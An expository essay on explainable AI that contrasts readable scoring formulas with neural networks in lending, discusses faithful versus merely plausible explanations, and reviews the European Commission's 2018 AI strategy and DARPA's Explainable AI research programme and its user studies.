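# Explainable AI as a policy priority, the research it funds and what explanations reveal

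## What it means to explain a model's decision

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of computer science that tries to show people why an AI system produced its output. Banks use AI systems to judge loan applications, doctors use them for diagnosis, and judges in some countries consult them before granting bail. Many of these systems work in ways that even their makers cannot follow. In April 2018 the European Commission named explainable AI as a field for European research funding.

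The aim of explaining a model's decisions is older than the term "explainable AI". *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) traces it to MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s with a large component for explaining its advice. MYCIN could show the rules behind its advice because people had written them by hand. Most current systems have no such rules because they learn their behaviour from data.

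### What training produces

A model is a program that turns inputs into an output using stored numbers called parameters. In machine learning, a training procedure sets these numbers instead of a programmer. It runs the model on past cases with known outcomes, such as loans that customers did or did not repay, measures the error, and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. It repeats this until the outputs match the known outcomes well.

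A neural network is a model with many parameters, arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by parameters, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result on. A developer can inspect every number in this calculation but lacks a way to get from the numbers to reasons. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of attempts to reverse-engineer networks, reports that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Examining single units is of limited help because the same unit often responds to several kinds of feature.

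A network may also learn a method that no person would think of. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognised fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. They also describe a small network that learned to add numbers around a clock face. It used a Fourier transform, a technique for breaking a signal into waves, where a person would add and carry. Researchers understood the method only in retrospect.

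### A lender's formula

Some models are easy to explain, and it helps to start with one. Suppose a lender scores each applicant like this:

score = 10 × monthly income in thousands of euros + 2 × years at current address − 15 × missed payments

A lender requires 30 points for a loan. One applicant earns €2,500 a month, has lived at her address for three years and has missed one payment. Her score is 25 + 6 − 15 = 16, so the lender refuses her.

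Here the formula is the explanation. She is 14 points short, and the missed payment took 15 points off her score, so without it she would have had 31 points and the loan. Either an income of €3,900 or ten years at the same address would also have been enough. She can check the arithmetic and dispute any of the three inputs. She also learns that her age, her nationality and the shops she uses are not in the formula, so they cannot have affected the score directly.

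Martens and colleagues point out that "why did the system deny me credit" and "why am I not credit-worthy" are different questions. The lender's formula fully answers the first question but does not answer the second. It may give points for a long stay at one address because people in the lender's records who stayed put tended to repay, but that does not mean that staying put makes anyone repay. Every explanation of a model, however good, has the same limit.

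### A network in its place

Lenders already use large networks in place of the formula. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that the digital bank Nubank runs for all its customers in one market, more than 100 million people. The model estimates whether a customer will default if the bank raises their credit limit. One part is a network of 330 million parameters that processes the customer's raw transactions, including amounts, dates and text descriptions. A second network processes 291 conventional features, such as average spending over a period or a credit bureau's score. The bank trains the two networks together.

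Reading every parameter in the larger network, at one per second without a break, would take a person more than ten years and would not reveal the reason for any decision. The conventional features are more useful for explanation because each has a name that a customer could understand. But the bank's engineers found that the network had learned its own unnamed equivalents of many of them, and that they could drop 90% of the features this made redundant with no loss in performance.

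The newer model achieved a relative gain of 1.25% in AUC, equivalent to a rise from 0.80 to 0.81, for example. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen customer who pays. Braithwaite and colleagues estimate that the gain was three times that of a typical successful model launch. It does not show how much accuracy the bank would lose by using a short formula, because the older model was not one. The older model combined many decision trees, a technique that Braithwaite and colleagues call relatively interpretable but Martens and colleagues classify as a black box.

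Other lenders have reason to do the same. In *PRAGMA*, Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues at Revolut (2026) tested networks of 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion parameters on banking histories that included customers' movements through the app. Of the six tasks, credit scoring improved most with network size. On a measure of how well a model identifies the few people who will default, the smallest network scored 70% higher than the existing model and the largest scored 130% higher. The tests were offline and Revolut published only relative figures, so the results do not show how accurate the models are or whether any of them is used to decide on loans.

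If the lender's network had given the applicant in the example the same 16 points, the lender could list everything that went into the network, hand over all the parameters, or experiment by changing an input and running the network again to see how the score changes. The parameters would help nobody. Much of what the field offers relies on such experiments, including counterfactual explanations, which state what change to the input would have led to a different result, and many feature attributions, which give each input a number for its share in the output. Even if each of Nubank's 291 features were a yes or no, there would be more combinations to try than there are atoms in the observable universe, so someone has to choose which experiments to run and which results to report.

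### Convincing and correct

The lender writes to the applicant that it refused her because of a missed payment. This is correct if the lender used the formula, but it may not be if the lender used the network. Perhaps the network gives the missed payment no weight, and her score is low because she withdraws cash at the end of the month. The letter is equally convincing either way, since people expect missed payments to count. She could then pay every bill on time for a year and apply again, and the lender would still refuse her because of the withdrawals, which its letter did not mention.

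Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities of an explanation. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it correctly reports what the model's output depended on. It can have either quality without the other. A faithful explanation of the fish classifier would have to mention fingers, and most people would take it for a mistake. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful does more damage. Jacovi and Goldberg describe what they call possibly the worst case, in which a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes such an explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

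Asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot settle whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that anyone who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Explanations can also help people make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary system that highlights parts of a text as the supposed grounds for its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would do better at their task, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system reached any answer.

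A test of faithfulness therefore has to involve the model itself. The most direct test is erasure, which means removing the input that the explanation names and checking whether the output changes. Removing the missed payment moves the applicant from 16 to 31 with the formula but leaves her at 16 with the network in the story, so the letter's explanation of the network fails the test.

Erasure can mislead too. Suppose the network refuses everyone who has a missed payment or an income below €3,000, and our applicant has both. Removing only the missed payment doesn't change the refusal, and neither does raising only her income. Neither input appears to matter when tested alone, even though the two together are the whole reason for the refusal. Jacovi and Goldberg attribute this weakness to the tests' assumption that each input contributes independently of the others, which holds exactly for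 the lender's formula but may not hold for a network.

They also doubt that any explanation of a complex model can be perfectly faithful, since an explanation simplifies and so loses information. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and particular inputs. That seems right, but it leaves room for abuse, because a selection of true statements can deceive. In one case that Martens and colleagues construct, a bank tells a woman that she would have got her loan with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a smaller loan. This is true of the model, but the bank doesn't tell her that she would also have got the loan if she were a man.

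### One decision or the whole model

Researchers call an explanation of a single output local and an explanation of the model's general behaviour global. The applicant's 16 points are a local explanation because they concern one decision, and the formula is a global one because it covers every applicant. The distinction hardly matters with a formula this short, because one line serves as both explanations.

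The difference between local and global explanations matters a good deal for a network. Suppose a network deducts 15 points for a missed payment from applicants who earn less than €3,000 and nothing from those who earn more. "A missed payment lowers the score by 15 points" is then faithful for the first group and false for the second. If half of all applicants fall into each group, a global summary might report an average deduction of 7.5 points, which is true of nobody. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter argue in *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) that a local approximation is accurate only for a particular slice of the model. It can mislead when someone applies it outside that slice.

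Explanations also differ in where they come from. An interpretable model, like the formula, is simple enough for a person to read and follow directly. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Lipton associates the first approach with the question "how does the model work?" and the second with "what else can the model tell me?" Martens and colleagues find it somewhat ironic that the post-hoc approach deals with a complicated model by adding another complicated algorithm, which leaves two systems to check.

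In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) concludes that developers should build interpretable models from the start when the stakes are high, and argues that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice. Jacovi and Goldberg accept the distinction but warn that claims that a model is "inherently interpretable" must be tested. Researchers had made this claim about attention, the part of a language model that weighs words against one another, until later work cast doubt on whether those weights show what the output depends on. Size can also make a model hard to understand. A formula with 291 terms would have the same form as the lender's, but hardly anyone could hold all of it in mind, even though each term would be readable on its own.

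### Who is asking

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) argue in *Interpretable to Whom?* that anyone who calls a system interpretable must say to whom. They distinguish six roles. In lending, most requests for explanations come from four kinds of people.

People affected by a decision want to do something about it. *Explaining the Black Box* (de Streel, Bibal and colleagues, 2020), a paper for the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe, lists what a refused borrower might do: contest the refusal if the bank used forbidden criteria, try a less strict bank, look for a cheaper home or pay off debts. These call for different explanations. To contest the decision, she needs to know everything that counted, including anything the bank would prefer not to disclose. To get a loan next time, she needs to know the smallest change that would get her approved, and a list of a hundred important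 features is useless to her if another €200 a month would be enough.

The professional who uses the system, here a loan officer, needs to know whether to rely on it in the case at hand. If the missed payment was the bank's own error, the officer can correct the mistake only if the system shows that the score depended on that payment, rather than just showing "16".

Developers want to find faults and improve the model, so they need more technical detail about its general behaviour than anyone else could absorb. Nubank's engineers, for instance, found a fault that no refused customer could have found: early repayments on certain purchases changed the dates of old transactions, which let information from the future leak into the data.

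A regulator or a court has to establish whether decisions were lawful, often long afterwards. Tomsett and colleagues note that an explanation generated for an investigation should be identical to one generated on the day, so the system must still respond as it did then. This is hard to do if the model changes constantly. The data change as well. For example, a payment that was pending when a lender made its decision may later be reversed, so the lender has to keep the records as they stood at the time.

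*Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) instead places the people who operate a system and the people it affects in a single community of users. This seems a mistake for lending, since the loan officer may be able to override the score and the applicant cannot. Their interests also conflict. Tomsett and colleagues expect lenders to worry that applicants who understand the system will game it, and Martens and colleagues observe that telling an applicant what income would have been enough reveals the bank's threshold.

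### No agreed definition

European rules on explanation do not specify which of these accounts a person should get. De Streel and colleagues state that law and ethics have no precise definition of AI explainability. The Commission's expert group applied the idea to a system's processes, its capabilities and its individual decisions. It also acknowledged that a particular output cannot always be explained, and that other measures, such as audits, may then be needed. In draft guidance from 2019, the British data protection authority listed six types of explanation, including who is responsible for the system and what its makers did to keep it fair and safe. A loan applicant could receive several accurate explanations of these types and still not know why the lender refused her.

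Wording that looks precise can still leave open what must be explained. In their guidance, Europe's data protection authorities ask for the "rationale behind" a decision "or the criteria relied on" in reaching it, as though the two were much the same. In the lender's case, the criteria are income, years at the address and missed payments, and the rationale is how they combine, using the numbers 10, 2 and 15. De Streel and colleagues arrange legal duties on a four-step scale: the main features behind a decision, all the features, the way they combine, and the whole model. Most models, including black boxes, can meet the weakest requirement, but only some interpretable models can meet the strongest.

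## The European Commission's 2018 strategy and its reasons

The European Commission made explainable AI a research priority on 25 April 2018 in *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, but did not settle which kind of explanation people should get. The 19-page strategy had three aims: more investment in AI and wider use of it, help for workers whose jobs it changes, and an ethical and legal framework. It was not binding and proposed no law on AI. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *European Commission's Strategy for AI, explained*, summed it up as "concrete funding for research projects, clear social goals and more thinking about everything else".

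### The priority and its two footnotes

The strategy discusses explainable AI in its parts on investment and on ethics and law. In the first, the European Commission listed six things the EU might fund from its long-term budget for 2021 to 2027. One was research in fields "such as explainable AI, unsupervised machine learning, energy and data efficiency". (Unsupervised machine learning finds patterns in unlabelled data.) Others included research centres, test sites and a centre for data sharing. The Commission did not say how much might go to explainable AI, and promised only that its budget proposals would "open the door" to such spending. In the part on ethics and law, it promised to support research on explainable AI in the near term and a pilot project to gather evidence on automated decisions and their biases.

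In a footnote explaining the term, the Commission says developers should build AI systems in a way that "allows humans to understand (the basis of) their actions", to increase transparency and reduce the risk of bias or error. The brackets allow for understanding either the action in full or only its basis. To understand the lender's refusal in full, the applicant would need the whole formula, but to understand its basis she might need only the list of criteria. The wording also leaves open whether the humans are applicants, loan officers, developers or regulators.

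The footnote concerns how developers build a system, which seems to favour interpretable models. A lender that uses the formula clearly complies, while one that uses a network and adds post-hoc explanations may not. But writing a short formula does not require a research programme, so the Commission probably had complex models in mind as well. This is an inference, since the Commission did not discuss the choice between the two approaches.

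The next footnote defines energy and data efficiency as "methods to use less data in order to train AIs", which covers only the data part.

### Why explainability

The European Commission gave its reasons for explainability in section 3.3 of the strategy, on the ethical and legal framework. It argued that people will trust AI more if they can see how it works, and that research on explainability is therefore important. It then repeated the footnote's sentence about transparency, bias and error.

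The Commission's argument starts with the public's general understanding of the technology and moves quickly to understanding particular systems and their decisions. Someone who knows how machine learning works may still have no idea why a bank refused her a loan, and she can learn exactly why without that knowledge. Explainability research mostly helps people understand particular systems and their decisions, and does much less for the public's general understanding.

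The timing may also have played a part. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, was to apply from 25 May 2018, one month after the strategy. It gives people who face fully automated decisions a right to meaningful information about the logic involved, which a company will struggle to provide if it cannot explain its own model. The Commission cited this right a few paragraphs before it turned to explainability. It may have wanted research that would make the right workable, but it did not draw that connection itself.

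The strategy was much more explicit about money. It cited figures from the consultancy McKinsey that put private investment in AI in 2016 at €2.4–3.2 billion in Europe, €6.5–9.7 billion in Asia and €12.1–18.6 billion in North America. At the midpoints, North American investment was about five and a half times European investment. The Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2020, made the gap look smaller, at less than four to one, by comparing the top of the European range with the bottom of the North American one.

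The Commission raised its spending on AI research to about €1.5 billion for 2018 to 2020, an increase of around 70%. It also wanted governments and companies to bring total AI investment in the EU to at least €20 billion by the end of 2020, and to more than €20 billion in each year of the following decade.

### Values as a competitive edge

Europe could not expect to win on spending alone, and it also had less consumer data. The European Commission noted that China had 800 million internet users and 1.4 billion mobile phone subscriptions, more than the United States and the EU combined. The Commission cited Europe's own strengths, including its researchers, its single market, its industrial and public data, and its manufacturers, which made more than a quarter of the world's industrial and professional service robots. It also counted the EU's values as an asset. It described the GDPR as a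 major step for building trust and wrote that the EU's approach "creates a competitive edge, by embracing change on the basis of the Union's values".

The strategy does not explain how ethical values would help European companies sell AI, but the Commission did so over the next three years. The European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), drawn up with the member states that December, said that leadership in ethics had "the potential to become a competitive advantage" for European businesses. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) made a stronger claim, describing ethical AI as "a win-win proposition" because respect for rights would make the public more willing to accept AI, and European companies, already known for safe products, would also become known for ethical and secure ones. In the White Paper, the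 European Commission added that a lack of trust was a main factor holding back the use of AI, along with a lack of investment and skills.

The Commission's argument is that good rules and explainable systems make AI trustworthy, and that people use AI more when they trust it. European companies, which have worked under these rules the longest, would then win customers at home and abroad. Explainability can contribute to competitiveness only if the later steps in this argument also hold.

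### Less data or more

The European Commission gave no reason in the strategy for wanting AI that trains on less data. Most of what it wrote about data supports using more. It stated that AI "needs vast amounts of data" and that systems are better at discovering even subtle relations in larger data sets. It therefore proposed an updated directive on the reuse of public sector information, guidance on sharing company data, new measures on health data and a support centre for organisations that want access to other people's data. As the Future of Privacy Forum pointed out, these plans dealt mainly with non-personal data such as traffic, weather and business registers.

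Opening up data and learning from less of it are compatible aims. A hospital treating 200 patients for a rare disease would benefit both from other hospitals' records and from a method that can learn from 200 cases. But the Commission did not make this argument, and readers have to infer any reason for the priority.

Three reasons could explain why the Commission wanted AI methods that need less data. Europe has a shortage of consumer data, which would make such methods attractive. They would also require fewer personal records, which suits a region with a strict privacy law. And they might save energy, because training runs a model over its examples repeatedly, so fewer examples usually mean less computation. The strategy's wording gives some support to the energy explanation, since energy and data efficiency appear in a single phrase in its list and the Commission promised to make AI "greener"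 a few lines later.

In its White Paper, the European Commission contrasted machine learning and deep learning (machine learning with networks of many layers) with symbolic approaches, in which people write the rules. It described the learned systems as hard to interpret and needing large volumes of data, so the two research priorities address weaknesses of the same kind of model. The Commission expected that combining learned and symbolic approaches would improve explainability, but it did not mention a reduction in the data needed.

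Elsewhere in the White Paper, the Commission acknowledged that Europe's weak position in consumer platforms put it at a disadvantage in access to data. It proposed to remedy this with more data of a different kind. It expected the volume of data produced worldwide to grow from 33 zettabytes in 2018 to 175 zettabytes in 2025 (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes), with much of the new data coming from industry, where Europe is stronger.

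The European Commission first stated a reason for supporting data-efficient AI in 2021. Its *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence 2021 Review* puts support for "frugal AI", meaning lighter models that need less data and energy, in the chapter on climate and the environment. A call for research proposals from the same year, *Verifiable robustness, energy efficiency and transparency for Trustworthy AI*, also places data efficiency under "greener AI". Saving energy is therefore the best-documented motive, but a reason given in 2021 is only weak evidence of what the Commission had in mind in 2018.

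### What became of the priority

The Coordinated Plan of December 2018 does not mention explainable AI or data efficiency by name, probably because it dealt mainly with 2019 and 2020, while the list in the April strategy concerned the years after that. In the meantime, the European Commission promised to include "ethics by design" in its calls for AI research proposals. This is the principle that developers should build ethical and legal requirements into a system from the start. One sentence in the plan describes the fairness, transparency and accountability of automated decisions as "important considerations".

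Data received much more attention, with its own chapter and measures such as a common database of cancer images and a link between genetic databases that would give researchers access to at least a million sequenced genomes by 2022. For the period after 2020, the Commission proposed up to €1 billion for a common European data space. A reader of this plan would have concluded that the Commission wanted more data and had little interest in methods that use less.

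The ethics guidelines that the Commission's expert group published in April 2019 also covered explainability. The group made "explicability" one of its ethical principles but accepted, as de Streel and colleagues noted, that some outputs cannot be explained. The guidelines contain seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including human oversight, privacy, transparency and accountability. The Commission's summary places explainability under transparency. According to the summary, organisations should explain how an algorithm reaches decisions "to the extent possible" and in a form that suits the people concerned, and research into ways of doing so should continue.

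The words "to the extent possible" considerably weaken the 2018 demand. A lender could adopt a network that nobody can explain and truthfully report that it had explained as much as possible. The summary partly offsets this by calling for more testing and stricter governance the less oversight people can exercise over a system. The Commission also asked for explanations of how far a system shapes an organisation's decisions and why the organisation uses it, which a lender can provide without explaining any individual score.

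The guidelines were voluntary. More than 350 organisations tested the accompanying checklist in the second half of 2019, and their feedback showed that in many sectors the law did not specifically cover transparency, traceability and human oversight.

By the time of the White Paper, the European Commission had a different argument: it was concerned that opaque systems make existing law hard to enforce. Authorities and affected people may be unable to check how a system contributed to a decision, and therefore whether the decision was lawful. People harmed by an AI system may also lack the evidence to bring a case. For a future law on high-risk AI, the Commission proposed that companies keep records of their training data and methods, so that doubtful decisions could be traced and verified later, and that they provide information about what a system can and cannot do. However, the six types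 of requirement it listed did not include explanations of individual decisions.

The same concern appears in the European Commission's *Fostering a European approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which accompanied the proposal for the AI Act, the EU's law on AI. The Commission wrote that it is often impossible to determine why a system reached a particular result, which can make it difficult to prove that the system treated someone unfairly when they applied for a job, a promotion or a public benefit.

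In its research plans of the same year, the European Commission replaced the label "explainable AI" with a broader one, "transparency in AI", which it listed among the areas it would fund, next to greener AI and unbiased AI systems. The call for proposals put explainability in the same area as guaranteed levels of performance and measures of a system's confidence. Applicants had to choose one of five areas, so a project could win money for trustworthy AI without working on explanations. The Commission also asked for systems that combine learning with symbolic methods. It had recommended this combination in the White Paper to improve explainability, but now listed it under a different area, whose objective was more intelligent and autonomous AI.

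### Does explanation produce trust?

The European Commission stated its premise most plainly in the call for proposals, where it sought research increasing users' understanding of how an AI system behaves "and therefore increasing trust in such systems".

The word "therefore" is hard to justify, because whether understanding a system makes people trust it depends on what they find out. An applicant who receives the lender's formula may accept the refusal as fair even though she dislikes it. If she learns from a faithful explanation of a network that she lost points for withdrawing cash at the end of the month, she may well trust the lender less. People who learned that an image model recognised fish by the anglers' fingers would have good reason to stop relying on it.

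Trust can also arise without understanding. An applicant who believed the lender's misleading letter about her missed payment might have trusted the lender more, since an explanation only has to be plausible to increase trust.

The European Commission's 2018 strategy also recognised ways to earn trust other than explanations. It expected safety standards to increase consumer trust, and said that a high level of safety and effective redress for victims help to build trust and acceptance. The Commission hoped to build a brand for AI on Europe's reputation for safe products, which owes little to explanations. Most drivers, for example, could not say how their brakes work, and rely instead on tests, liability law and the experience of other drivers.

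More trust is also not always better. People should trust an unreliable system less, and a good explanation would help them see that it is unreliable. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights punctuation when its answer is wrong, which is useful because it makes users suspicious of those answers. The European Commission came close to this point in 2019, when it wrote that AI should be "worthy of the public's trust", which is a requirement for the system itself. Increasing trust only requires changing the public's attitude, and a company can do that without improving its system.

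The difference affects what research gets rewarded, because the call required every project to measure its progress with indicators. A team that chose users' trust as its indicator could do well by making explanations more persuasive, even if they became no more faithful. A team that instead tried to help users tell right answers from wrong ones would need to know which answers were right, and might count a fall in trust as a success.

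The Commission's other reasons for explainability are stronger because they do not depend on anyone's attitude. Finding bias or error and establishing whether a decision was lawful both require an accurate explanation of what the output depended on. Both are worthwhile even if the explanation embarrasses the company that provides it. However, these reasons do not show that post-hoc explanations can serve either purpose, and Rudin's objection to explaining black boxes applies here too.

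### Does trust produce an advantage?

The economic half of the argument has little evidence behind it. The European Commission complained in 2018 that many debates about AI relied on "opinions, hearsay and assumptions". But the footnote to its own claim about a competitive edge cites the EU treaty article that lists the Union's values and does not mention markets. The White Paper gives no source for its statement that a lack of trust holds back the use of AI.

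Some of the strategy's figures suggest more ordinary obstacles to using AI than distrust. In 2017, 25% of large companies in the EU and 10% of small and medium-sized ones used big data analytics. Only one in five of the smaller companies was highly digitised, and companies that keep their records on paper have little use for AI even if they trust it. A third of the workforce also lacked basic digital skills.

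The Commission's hope that European rules would become the global standard is also in tension with the idea that they would give European companies an edge. If American and Chinese companies followed the same rules, a European company could no longer stand out by following them. It might keep a head start because it had complied for longer, but larger rivals with more money could catch up.

Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, criticised the results in *Position Paper on the 2021 'Coordinated Plan on AI'*. He supported AI in line with European values but found that the EU had "severely fallen behind in the global tech race". He blamed shortages of legal certainty, high-quality data, harmonised rules, funding, research, skills and infrastructure. These shortages mostly affect the people who build AI, and more trust among its users would not remove them. His criticism does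 not refute the Commission's argument, because the AI Act was still a proposal in 2022 and could not yet have produced any advantage.

The strategy also had broad support. The European Economic and Social Committee welcomed the revised plan in *AI* (2021), by 235 votes to none with seven abstentions. The committee advises the EU's institutions on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, so its members included people who would bear the cost of new rules.

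The single market is a better economic argument for common EU rules than trust is. The European Commission reported that, by 2020, Germany's Data Ethics Commission had called for rules with five levels of risk, Denmark had launched a prototype data ethics seal and Malta had introduced voluntary certification. A company that wanted to sell one system across the EU might soon have had to meet several sets of requirements. Common rules spare it that expense even if they don't make customers trust AI more.

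The Commission also had a non-economic defence. In 2019 it called respect for fundamental rights "essential in itself", with public acceptance and competitiveness as additional benefits. On this view, if a system rejects a job applicant because of her sex, she should be able to find out, even if this damages trust in the system and loses its European maker a sale.

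## The research programmes of DARPA and the European Union

When the European Commission named explainable AI as a research priority in April 2018, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) had been paying for a large programme on it for almost a year. DARPA funds research for the US military. According to XAITK, the website of the programme's software toolkit, DARPA drew up its Explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021.

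DARPA intended its explainable AI programme for soldiers and intelligence analysts. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, a 2019 progress report by Gunning and Aha, describes an analyst who must decide which of a system's many alerts to investigate, and an operator who sends an autonomous vehicle along a route and has to judge how to use it on later missions. Each works with the same system repeatedly, so it helps them to know where it tends to fail. DARPA's definition of explainable AI therefore includes the system's strengths and weaknesses and how it will behave in future, as well as the reason for an output. The lender's letter to its refused applicant does not address the system's strengths, weaknesses or future behaviour.

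The programme aimed for "appropriate" trust, meaning that users know when to rely on the system and when not to. This is a better goal than the increase in trust that the Commission later asked for. DARPA was less careful in its budget request, *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), where it argued that developers, users and senior leaders had to "feel confident enough to deploy and use" AI systems. An explanation that was merely persuasive could also give them that confidence.

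### What DARPA spent

DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2018) lists $11.1 million for the programme in fiscal year 2017. The 2019 budget document lists $17.4 million for 2018, $18.8 million for 2019 and a request for $26.1 million for 2020. If Congress granted that request in full, the four-year total was about $73 million, or an average of about $6 million for each of the twelve research teams. This total excludes fiscal 2021, when the programme's last months fell.

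DARPA soon began to fund an alternative to explanation as well. It described this second programme, Assured Autonomy, as an outgrowth of Explainable AI. The programme aimed to guarantee that learning systems stay within safe limits by using mathematical proof, simulation and monitoring, which do not require anyone to understand why a system acts as it does. For 2018 to 2020, DARPA budgeted $58.8 million for Assured Autonomy, almost as much as the $62.3 million it budgeted for Explainable AI.

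### Models, interfaces and psychology

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a briefing for prospective bidders, Gunning (2016) divided the work into explainable models, explanation interfaces and the psychology of explanation. Eleven teams from universities and companies each built a model and an interface to present its explanations. Another team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied what makes an explanation work for the person who receives it. The Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator.

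DARPA assumed that models that are easier to explain are usually less accurate. It illustrated this with a graph that ranked deep learning as the most accurate and the hardest to explain, and decision trees as the least accurate and the easiest to explain. The teams were to find techniques that did well on both. Gunning and Aha call the graph "notional", so its points do not represent measurements. The assumption is a large part of the case for explaining opaque models, because a lender, for example, would have little reason to use an opaque model if a readable one were just as accurate.

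DARPA encouraged the teams to try different approaches. They could change a deep network so that it learned features people recognise, train a more readable kind of model, or treat a finished model as a black box and experiment on it. Most worked with deep networks. The defence contractor Raytheon BBN matched individual units in a network with concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so that its system could justify calling an object a bicycle by pointing to those parts. Texas A&M University trained a simpler model to mimic a deep network and took its explanations from the simpler one. The University of Texas at Dallas came closer to what Rudin recommends by working with a family of probabilistic models that includes decision trees.

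Charles River Analytics, a research company, developed the method most likely to produce faithful explanations. Its software first looked for where a network represents concepts that people use. It then systematically added and removed those concepts and built a causal model of their effect on the output. This extends the erasure test from single inputs to whole concepts. The explanation draws on what the network did in those experiments. The company demonstrated the method on a pedestrian detection system and a system that plays the Atari game Amidar.

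Other ideas carried more risk of misleading users. Gunning and Aha mention that researchers could extend image-captioning programs by training a second network to produce explanations without identifying the features that the original network had used. Such a network might write "two wheels and handlebars" under every bicycle, including those that the original had recognised by the cycle lane. The University of California, Berkeley, proposed using a model of the user's beliefs to choose explanations. A system could use such a model to persuade users as well as to teach them.

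### How the teams tested explanations on people

Gunning and Aha write that it would be convenient to measure explainability automatically, but that an explanation's effectiveness depends on how far it helps people. The programme therefore required experiments. Each team trained its model, measured its accuracy and then had people carry out a task under four conditions:

- the system explained every output;
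- it gave only partial explanations;
- it gave none;
- people used a conventional system that could not explain itself.

The design separates the effect of the explanations from the effect of the new model. If loan officers make better decisions with a new explainable system than with the old one, the explanations may have helped them, or the new system may be more accurate. Comparing the new system with and without its explanations shows whether the explanations helped. Comparing the new system without explanations to the conventional one shows the effect of changing the model, and testing partial explanations shows which parts were useful.

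The teams then measured how satisfied people were with the explanations, how well they understood the system and did the task, and whether they trusted the system when they should have. They also assessed the explanations against a list of criteria for good ones.

Satisfaction is the weakest of these measures. It included users' ratings of how accurate an explanation was, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people could judge this only if they already understood the model. The test of understanding is much better because people had to predict what the system would do in new situations, and an explanation with no connection to the model would seldom help them do that.

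Good predictions do not prove that an explanation is faithful. Suppose a lender tells its loan officers that the network penalises missed payments, when it actually penalises cash withdrawals at the end of the month. The officers may still predict most refusals correctly, because the same customers may do both. They would go wrong only with customers who do one and not the other. An erasure test would reveal the mistake, but the programme's shared list of measures did not include one.

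### What the studies found

About 12,700 people had taken part in the programme's user studies by 2021, according to *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a summary by Turek, who was then managing the programme at DARPA. Some 10,800 of them, or 85%, took part unsupervised, for instance on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Researchers guided the other 1,900 in person or by video call.

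Using online workers in these studies fits poorly with DARPA's original plan. DARPA told bidders in its *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) that the intended user was an expert in the subject but not in AI, and that it would choose people with average expertise in the subject for the second phase. Online workers can judge photographs of everyday scenes about as well as anyone else, but they are a poor substitute for drone operators, so results from these studies may not apply to the people DARPA wanted to help.

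Turek's first finding is that users prefer systems that explain their decisions over systems that only give decisions. This preference is weak evidence of the explanations' quality, since people would probably also prefer the lender's misleading letter to a bare refusal.

Turek reports that explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help. Explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong, and particularly useful in unusual cases. But the effort of interpreting them could make people perform worse. Turek does not give the size of these effects, so it is unclear how much explanations helped.

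A loan officer benefits most from an explanation when the system's score is wrong, but she does not know in advance which scores are wrong, so she has to read the explanations for all of them. If the system is right 95 times out of 100, she reads 100 explanations to benefit from five. A busy officer may well stop reading them. DARPA did tell bidders that systems should convey their uncertainty, and one remedy might be to show explanations only when the system's confidence is low. That would still miss the wrong scores it gives with high confidence.

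In a Berkeley study of self-driving cars, users could give the driving system advice as written rules, and the system changed its behaviour accordingly. The advice made the car safer and raised trust significantly more than explanations alone did. People may care more about being able to correct a system than about hearing its reasons. An applicant refused by a bank because of a missed payment might feel the same if the bank had recorded it by mistake.

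### Evidence that explanations say something about the model

Some of the programme's results bear more directly on faithfulness. Rutgers University and GE Healthcare worked on a system that looks for collapsed lungs in medical images. To explain a decision, their method showed radiologists earlier images chosen to best teach a person how the system decides. Afterwards the radiologists could predict the system's answer better than whether the patient had a collapsed lung. Medical knowledge alone would not produce that pattern, so they had apparently learned something about the system itself, perhaps including its mistakes. The result does not show whether this would lead to better diagnoses.

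Berkeley used explanations to improve a model's accuracy. Its technique, Guided Zoom, locates the parts of an image that a network relied on for its decision and compares them with the evidence the network relied on in training. If the two do not match, it can correct the decision. The improvement was modest but appeared in every test:

| Task | Ordinary network | With Guided Zoom |
|---|---|---|
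| Telling bird species apart | 82.3% | 85.0% |
| Telling dog breeds apart | 86.9% | 88.3% |
| Telling aircraft types apart | 87.5% | 88.9% |

The highlighted parts help to correct the decision, which suggests that they had something to do with it, although a closer look at the bird might help even if the first decision was based on something else.

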